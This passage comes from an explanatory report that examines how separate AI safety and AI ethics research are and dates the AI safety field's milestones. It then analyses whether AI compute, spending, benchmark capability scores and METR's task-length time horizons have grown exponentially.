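We cannot determine whether a community's members are right about AI by studying their habits. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine neighbouring groups in depth, so they could not show that AI safety is more closed than other fields.

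In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. AI ethics deals with harms such as unfair decisions and loss of privacy. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If two groups of similar size collaborated at random, about half of their collaborations would stay within a group, so there is a real divide.

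The figure needs care, however. For safety researchers alone the share was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. The total can be higher than both because a collaboration between the groups counts against each of them but only once in the total. For every such collaboration, the percentages imply about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

These numbers don't include a separate group for people who do both, yet Roytburg and Miller classed 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) as mixed. They must have either left these authors out of the calculation or assigned them to one side, and either choice makes the two fields look more separate than they are.

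Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because a few people provide most of it. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety to ethics. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from some researchers having very many co-authors. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% by chance, which is a clearer sign of separation.

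The study begins in 2020, so it cannot show whether the two fields were separate at the start. The fields may now be growing closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of safety papers have become more like those of ethics papers, although they warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike.

### Replies to the charge of insularity

Critics have gone further, arguing that the community is too closed for its ideas to get proper scrutiny. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff live in the same few places and often know each other socially. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Insularity may also lead researchers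 to duplicate work. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers, ignore academic venues and rediscover old methods.

Researchers in the field gave Transformer several replies:

- Academics would not listen. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most of them considered the subject "very fringe".
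- Universities cannot afford the research. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips.
- Peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

Machine-learning researchers in general also rely on preprints, so safety researchers are less unusual in this than they may seem.

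The complaint about academics fits the scepticism of the AAAI panel in 2009, but the Singularity Institute also chose not to publish most of its mathematics. The other two replies apply only to recent years. In 2005 there were no frontier models to train, and no part of AI was moving so fast that a paper would be out of date before reviewers read it.

When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they gave some less flattering reasons: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to. All of this helps explain why the community built its own venues, but it still went without the criticism that outsiders would have provided.

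Technical researchers may still be somewhat inward-looking. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that those with a technical focus worked across disciplines less often than the others. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so the survey probably under-represented researchers who never mix with the other field.

### The best-supported date for each test

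The best date for the first published argument is 1960, when Wiener's article gave a full argument. Turing's 1951 radio talk was not published in his lifetime, and Good's 1959 passage was very short.

If serious AI safety research includes work on preventing any harm by an AI agent, the first technical paper dates from 1994. If the paper has to be about catastrophe, there is no clear starting date, but it falls somewhere between *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which had no working method, and *Corrigibility* (2015), which clearly qualifies.

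The Singularity Institute's founding in 2000 is the most certain of the six dates, although the institute only later shifted from building AI to working on safety. Oxford's was the first university institute to work on AI safety, but Berkeley's centre, founded in 2016, is a better candidate if we count only those that work mainly on AI safety.

The term "AI safety" was in print by 2011 and in general use by about 2015. *Concrete Problems*, from 2016, is the stronger choice for the first mainstream agenda because it came from people who built learning systems and it proposed experiments on such systems. One could also argue for the research priorities that accompanied the open letter of January 2015, but they ranged well beyond computer science, and only one of their three authors, Russell, was a leading AI researcher.

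If serious research means sustained work on keeping control of advanced AI, it therefore began in the early 2000s, when a handful of people did it and few outsiders checked their work. A research field that other scientists could join and test emerged only around 2015 or 2016. It was still tiny, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker estimated that about 100 people worked on the problem full time in 2016.

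## What in AI has grown exponentially?

The computing power behind the largest AI systems was already doubling within months when AI safety was still a tiny field. Computing power and spending have both grown exponentially for years at a time, which anyone can check because computing power can be counted in operations and spending in dollars. AI systems have also become much more capable, but capability has no natural unit, so it is harder to establish whether it has grown exponentially.

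### Moore's law and Kurzweil's forecast

Gordon Moore, research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based the best-known exponential in computing on five data points. For the years 1959 to 1964, he plotted the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. In 1965 he forecast that this number would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. Chip makers kept up with the forecast, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and Moore then revised it to a doubling every two years. The industry treated the forecast, known as Moore's law, as a schedule, so it lasted partly because engineers worked to meet it.

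Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, saw Moore's law as one stage of a longer trend. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The number grew faster than exponentially, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

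Kurzweil attributed the exponential growth of computing power to a feedback loop in which better computers help people learn how to build even better ones. He argued that computing power would therefore grow exponentially even if spending stayed constant, and that the growth rate would rise if spending also grew exponentially. He accepted that any one technology, such as the vacuum tube, follows a sigmoid curve, but he expected a new technology to take over whenever an old one approached its limit. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 but that computing power would keep growing exponentially.

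He also expected that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a brain has. He estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that each perform 200 calculations per second.

The predicted acceleration has not appeared in AI chips. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his data implies a doubling about every 11 months in the mid-2020s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, reports on its *Trends in AI* page (2026) that the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. This is still exponential growth, but slower than the rate Kurzweil reported in 2001. However, the data cover only a short period and one kind of machine.

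The main objection to Kurzweil is that fast hardware does not make a machine intelligent. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued this in a 2011 article. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, human-level AI also needs software, and there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought brain science was moving too slowly for the first to succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

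Kurzweil had already written in 2001 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and had proposed getting the software by scanning a brain and copying its design. In his reply to Allen, *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book.

Allen was right that a hardware trend can only help predict when hardware will be available. But developers built language models by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, an approach Kurzweil had also mentioned, and did not need a detailed science of the brain or a brain scan. The networks improved as developers used more computing power, so hardware has mattered more directly to capability than Allen's argument suggests.

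### Training compute

Training compute is the best-documented input to AI. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, estimated it in two ways. Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers counted the operations in the model and multiplied by the amount of training. Otherwise they worked from the hardware. AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, trained for about five and a half days (475,200 seconds) on two graphics cards. Each card could perform at most 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, and OpenAI assumed that training used a third of this:

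2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 475,200 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

Direct counting gave 4.7 × 10^17, so the two methods agreed well in this case. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three for recent systems and a factor of ten for those before 2012.

From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, much like Moore's law. OpenAI found that from 2012 onward it doubled every 3.4 months. Compute rose 300,000-fold in the roughly five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing Go, whereas at the earlier rate it would have risen about sixfold.

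Later researchers revised the 3.4-month figure because it depended heavily on which systems OpenAI had chosen and where its series ended. OpenAI had picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and its series ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large project. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added large experiments up to 2021 and found that the largest run had less than doubled in three years, while the 3.4-month trend would have produced more than ten doublings.

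In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the training compute of a larger set of systems. Their chart, which Burden reprints, shows a doubling time of 5.7 months from 2010 to about 2015 and 9.9 months after that. Burden's own text still gives 3.4 months, as do many other accounts.

Cost was another reason to doubt the original trend. In a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) warned that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI put the hardware for the largest runs at several million dollars and the world's yearly hardware budget at $1 trillion. If a $5 million machine doubled in price every 3.4 months, it would cost that entire budget after about five years. Cheaper chips would have delayed this only briefly.

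Growth has since been slower than OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. As of mid-2026, the largest training run it had estimated was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier. That run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, a billion times AlexNet's total. This amounts to 30 doublings in under 13 years, with an average of just over five months per doubling.

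If the trend continued, the largest training run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. However, leading companies rarely publish the details needed for an estimate, so outsiders cannot confirm whether the closed models of 2026 are still on the trend.

### Spending and efficiency

Developers can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more computing per dollar. The first four rows of the table come from Epoch AI, with the doubling time for training costs calculated from the yearly rate. The last row is the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

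| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2× to 6× | 4.6 to 12 months |

The rates for cost and chip performance multiply to 5.2, so together they roughly account for the growth in training compute. About three-quarters of that growth, measured in doublings, came from companies spending more, so the trend will last only as long as they can and want to keep increasing their spending. Epoch AI describes capital spending on AI as already approaching $1 trillion a year, OpenAI's 2018 figure for hardware spending worldwide.

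The rate of exponential growth can also change. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, compared with 2.5-fold a year now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. That growth is almost certainly a brief surge, because a year of monthly doubling would increase their use 4,096-fold.

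Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods reach the same performance with less compute, and uncertainty about how fast it rises matters a great deal over several years. If compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency doubles, the combined effect is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute each year. If efficiency instead grows sixfold, the equivalent increase is 30-fold. Over five years, these rates compound to the equivalent of 100,000 times and 24 million times the original compute.

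The range is wide because researchers have to infer efficiency from other data. Epoch AI combines the trend in capability with data on training compute, then estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. These effects are hard to separate because compute and methods have improved together. Some methods may also help large models more than small ones, in which case no single rate is correct.

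AI users also benefit from falling prices. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Counting the operations chips can perform may understate how much useful work they do. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

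### What ten times the compute buys

A simple scaling law for compute is:

L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−0.05)

L is the error, C is training compute, and k is a constant. L∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every next word in a text. The second term is the reducible error. The exponent varies between studies, and −0.05 is only an example.

Increasing compute tenfold cuts the reducible error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible error by 11%, for a total cut of 21%. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times as much compute (2^20).

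If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible error falls by about 8% a year and halves in 8.6 years. Better algorithms would make it fall faster. Exponential growth in compute therefore reduces error steadily but modestly. Forecasts that capability will explode because compute is growing exponentially don't account for how slowly error falls as compute grows.

The formula applies to the error in predicting words, which matters to users only through its effect on what a model can do. A small reduction in error might barely change an ordinary conversation but let a model finish a proof that it used to get wrong. Small reductions therefore don't imply that AI improves only modestly. People have to test what models can do to find out how much they have improved.

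### A single score for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

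The index's units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on an early version. Epoch AI later stretched the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It has also changed the statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Scores from different editions are therefore not safe to compare.

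On the present scale, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. When it instead divided the data by date, it found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Both comparisons show that progress sped up in 2024, but by different amounts.

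Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 174 for the best model in late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that it scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched it, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. Two models are too few to show that the trend has sped up again.

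### Epoch's test of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether apparent accelerations in AI progress were real or due to chance. It examined four measures: the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; an index from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2; and the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. It used the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a straight line in that series already meant exponential growth in task length.

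They fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant, but different for reasoning models and others |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
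| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at t0 |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. The researchers therefore used cross-validation, which tests a curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on models released in the following six months. They then repeated this process, adding one model to the data each time. They also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve predicted best.

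Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but WeirdML did not. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so the test supports a speed-up in 2024 but does not show whether progress is still getting faster.

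All three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in both, so developers can easily train models on them by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

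A change in the tests might explain part of the result. Many hard new benchmarks in mathematics and programming appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If these benchmarks favour what the new models do best, an index that includes them will rise faster even if general ability doesn't. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits both this explanation and Epoch's. A broad set of tests that stayed the same from 2022 to 2026 could help decide between the two, but models would have come close to full marks on most tests that old.

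### Why test scores follow an S-shape

No model can score more than 100% on an ordinary test. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* uses this to criticise Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who had fitted exponential curves to four benchmarks. On one of them, GDPval, AI competes with human experts. Mollick's GDPval curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. On another, GPQA Diamond, scores had risen from about 12% to 94%, and the curve overestimated the scores of the eight newest models.

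The post is right that an exponential is the wrong curve for such scores. But it goes on to conclude that AI itself is improving more slowly, which does not follow. Suppose a model's capability rises by exactly one unit a year. On a benchmark with a = 1 that starts out three units too hard for it, the formula gives these yearly scores:

5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%

Growth in the scores speeds up and then slows down, although capability rose at a constant pace throughout. Any steadily improving system will produce this S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, on a fixed test. The slowdown near the top shows that the test has few hard questions left, and the model's progress may or may not be slowing as well.

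When Epoch released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported. Scores could then rise by at most 2.4 points, however much the models improved.

The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, which could explain some of the rise but is unlikely to explain most of it.

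Higher scores can also come from spending more on each answer. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, another of Mollick's four tests, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, according to the post, compared with $1.27 for a lower-scoring rival and a fraction of a cent for the oldest model. A chart of the best scores over time therefore reflects both better models and larger budgets for running them.

### The missing unit of capability

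Another difficulty is that people can plot the same results as a sigmoid, an exponential or a straight line. The table shows the two FrontierMath results in three forms. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The last column assumes that progress, as measured by the ECI formula, was steady between the two dates.

| Measure | July 2025 | September 2026 | Shape |
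|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 97.6% | Sigmoid |
| Odds of a right answer | 1 to 19 | 41 to 1 | Exponential, doubling about every six weeks |
| Natural logarithm of the odds | −2.9 | 3.7 | Straight line |

All three are valid. They rank the models in the same order, and each can be converted into the others. In the ECI formula, the odds of a right answer are e^(a(C − D)), so a linear rise in the index is also an exponential rise in the odds. The odds on this test rose about 770-fold, but few people would say that AI had become 770 times better at mathematics.

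Prediction error has the same problem. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity over time of its base models, which are trained only to predict text, and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. It equals e raised to the prediction error, so when the error falls in a straight line, perplexity falls exponentially.

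Geologists face a similar choice with earthquakes. An earthquake of magnitude 7 releases about 32 times as much energy as one of magnitude 6, so equal steps in magnitude correspond to equal ratios of energy. This is clear to anyone who knows the scale, because energy is a physical quantity with its own unit. The ECI has no known underlying quantity comparable to energy, so nobody can say whether a rise from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as one from 160 to 170.

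The choice of scale also affects claims about acceleration. Stretching the scale can make gradual acceleration look like constant progress. A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because a smooth stretch bends the whole curve and cannot create a corner at one date. Epoch's evidence that the pace changed suddenly in 2024 is therefore stronger than any claim about the curve's exact shape, unless the new benchmarks changed the scale at that time.

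A claim of exponential growth has a clear meaning if the quantity has a true zero, so that one value can be twice another. Compute, spending and the price of a fixed level of performance all qualify. So does the time a skilled person needs for a task, which is why METR's time horizons are so prominent in this debate. The claim should also specify a doubling time and a period, and an exponential should predict later data better than a straight line or a sigmoid does. The claim applies only to the quantity measured, so anyone who infers from a doubling of compute that AI has become twice as intelligent would still need to define "twice as intelligent".

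## Is the length of task that AI can complete growing exponentially?

On METR's software tests, the length of task that AI can complete grew exponentially from 2019 until at least early 2026. In 2019 the best model completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 seconds. By February 2026 the best model could do the same with tasks that take about 12 hours, an increase of about 14 doublings. Researchers disagree about how fast the length doubles, whether growth has begun to slow, and what the results imply about ordinary work.

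### How METR measures task length

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has six steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score. The 2025 paper used 170, from recognising a type of file (3 seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours).
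2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the paper. If a task has a graded score, an attempt succeeds when it reaches a level that represents human performance.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
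5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
6. METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, so p is 50% when t equals h.

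METR puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. Suppose that β is 0.6 and the logarithms have base 2. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of completing it is:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × 2)) ≈ 0.77

A 4-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance falls to 23%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than one 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work.

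The 50% is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always completed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which kinds of task a model handles well can therefore rely on it for those tasks much more than the average suggests.

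Agents improved partly because they got better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the newer reasoning model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did this in only 2 of 32. The newer model gave up too early more often, in 16 failures compared with 8 for GPT-4, though its failures were on harder tasks.

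### How fast the length has doubled

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If METR's tasks were unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be overestimated, but the growth rate would change little.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR expanded its tests to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows of the table give its results, and the last row comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

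| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

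The doubling time depends on both the starting date and the choice of tasks:

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original 170 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| Since 2023 | Original 170 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023 | Expanded 228 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | Original 170 | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024 | Expanded 228 | 89 days | 17× |

Growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run trend on both sets of tasks. The exact rate is much less certain, because changing the tasks raised the estimate from 10-fold to 17-fold a year. On the new tasks, the estimated task length was 35% lower than before for the early version of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

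In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% reduction equals about a month of progress at the 89-day rate, so the correction makes little difference overall. The first five horizons in the table predate it.

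### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left few failures for estimating its limit, so the interval around its estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans nearly four doublings, or 11 months of progress even at the 89-day rate. A single estimate this wide is too uncertain to determine whether AI sped up between two models released a few months apart. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged people to take the warnings about noise in this result seriously.

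Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded tests "now nearly saturated". On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tests could not have distinguished well between a true horizon of 20 hours and one of 100.

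METR responded by adding tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, covers the abilities that matter most for AI research.

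Longer tasks raise the maximum task length that METR can measure, but timing people on them is expensive. A person who works 8 hours a day needs more than four weeks for a 167-hour task, and METR would want several people to complete it. As tasks get longer, METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would need.

### Horizons at 80% success

Half the time is too seldom for most uses, so METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. In the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with β = 0.6, it is about 12 minutes:

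1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × log2(60/12))) ≈ 0.80

The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the 50% horizon. A user who needs 80% reliability therefore gets about the same exponential growth with a delay. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it needs about 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at the long-run rate, to reach the 50% horizon's current length.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. Extending the example curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about 18 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable. METR has not published 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate.

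*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation for failure on long tasks: an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work. Its success rate would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If an agent completed 50% of 60-minute tasks, it would complete 25% of 120-minute tasks and 80% of tasks of about 19 minutes. METR measured shorter 80% horizons, of 10 to 15 minutes for a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Agents fail at more of the short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, probably because some short tasks require an ability they lack.

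### Has growth begun to slow?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data fit a sigmoid at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed on 6 June 2025. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They did not claim to have shown that progress was levelling off, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

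METR had also considered sigmoids and placed the inflection point far in the future. The two groups reached different answers partly because they measured error differently. Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error in the horizons, while METR uses the squared error in the logarithms of the horizons. The table shows how each method treats two possible errors in a curve.

| Prediction and measurement | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
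|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes predicted, 170 measured | 900 | 0.03 |
| 3 minutes predicted, 2 seconds measured | 9 | 20 |

The second error hardly affects a fit in minutes, even though the prediction is 90 times too long. Such a fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and a sigmoid can follow any small bend among them. A fit in logarithms treats equal ratios as equal errors, so the models of 2019 and 2020 influence it as much as the newest ones.

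A logarithmic scale suits these data better because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the estimated horizon. GPT-4's interval runs from about half its estimated horizon to twice it. The intervals for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 are far wider in minutes but similar in proportion, at about 0.6 to 1.7 times the horizon for o3 and 0.5 to 2.3 times for Opus 4.5. Ge and colleagues calculated a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons were in minutes, as the size of these errors suggests, the sigmoid missed by about 5 minutes on average and the exponential by 18. But METR's interval for the newest of the 15 models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ran from 81 to 411 minutes. A curve that passes within 5 minutes of such uncertain points is probably fitting noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were designed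 to minimise different errors, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

Later models provide a better test. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. A curve that fits both reaches about 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June. The curve is at half its ceiling there, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes.

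Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the same original tasks. Ge and colleagues' paper did not include it among its 15 models, although METR had published a result for it in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. The 289-minute score alone does not refute the curve, because its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes 200.

The ceiling has to be adjusted for the next models because they were tested on the expanded tasks, on which recent models score higher. Interpolating between o3 and GPT-5 on those tasks gives a horizon of about 156 minutes for 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of about 310 minutes (just over 5 hours). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice the ceiling, and the bottom of its interval was close to the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least three times the ceiling.

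The sigmoid with an inflection point in June 2025 was therefore almost certainly wrong. METR's long-run exponential was also too slow. The table compares the February 2026 result with three predictions, two of which start from earlier models' horizons on the expanded tasks.

| Curve | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line through GPT-4 and o3 | 2.8 hours |
| Ge and colleagues' sigmoid, adjusted for the new tasks | At most about 5 hours |
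| Exponential from o3, doubling every 207 days | 5.4 hours |
| METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

By February, the exponential was only slightly above the sigmoid's ceiling, so the result from that one model could not have shown which curve was right. The more important evidence is that horizons kept rising quickly after they should have been levelling off under the sigmoid.

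None of this rules out a sigmoid with a later inflection and a higher ceiling. METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because tiny differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Two technologies in succession

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting curve, in which progress comes from two technologies. A model's base ability comes from its size, its data and its ordinary training, and its reasoning ability comes from the extra training that makes it a reasoning model. Each follows a sigmoid, and they multiply:

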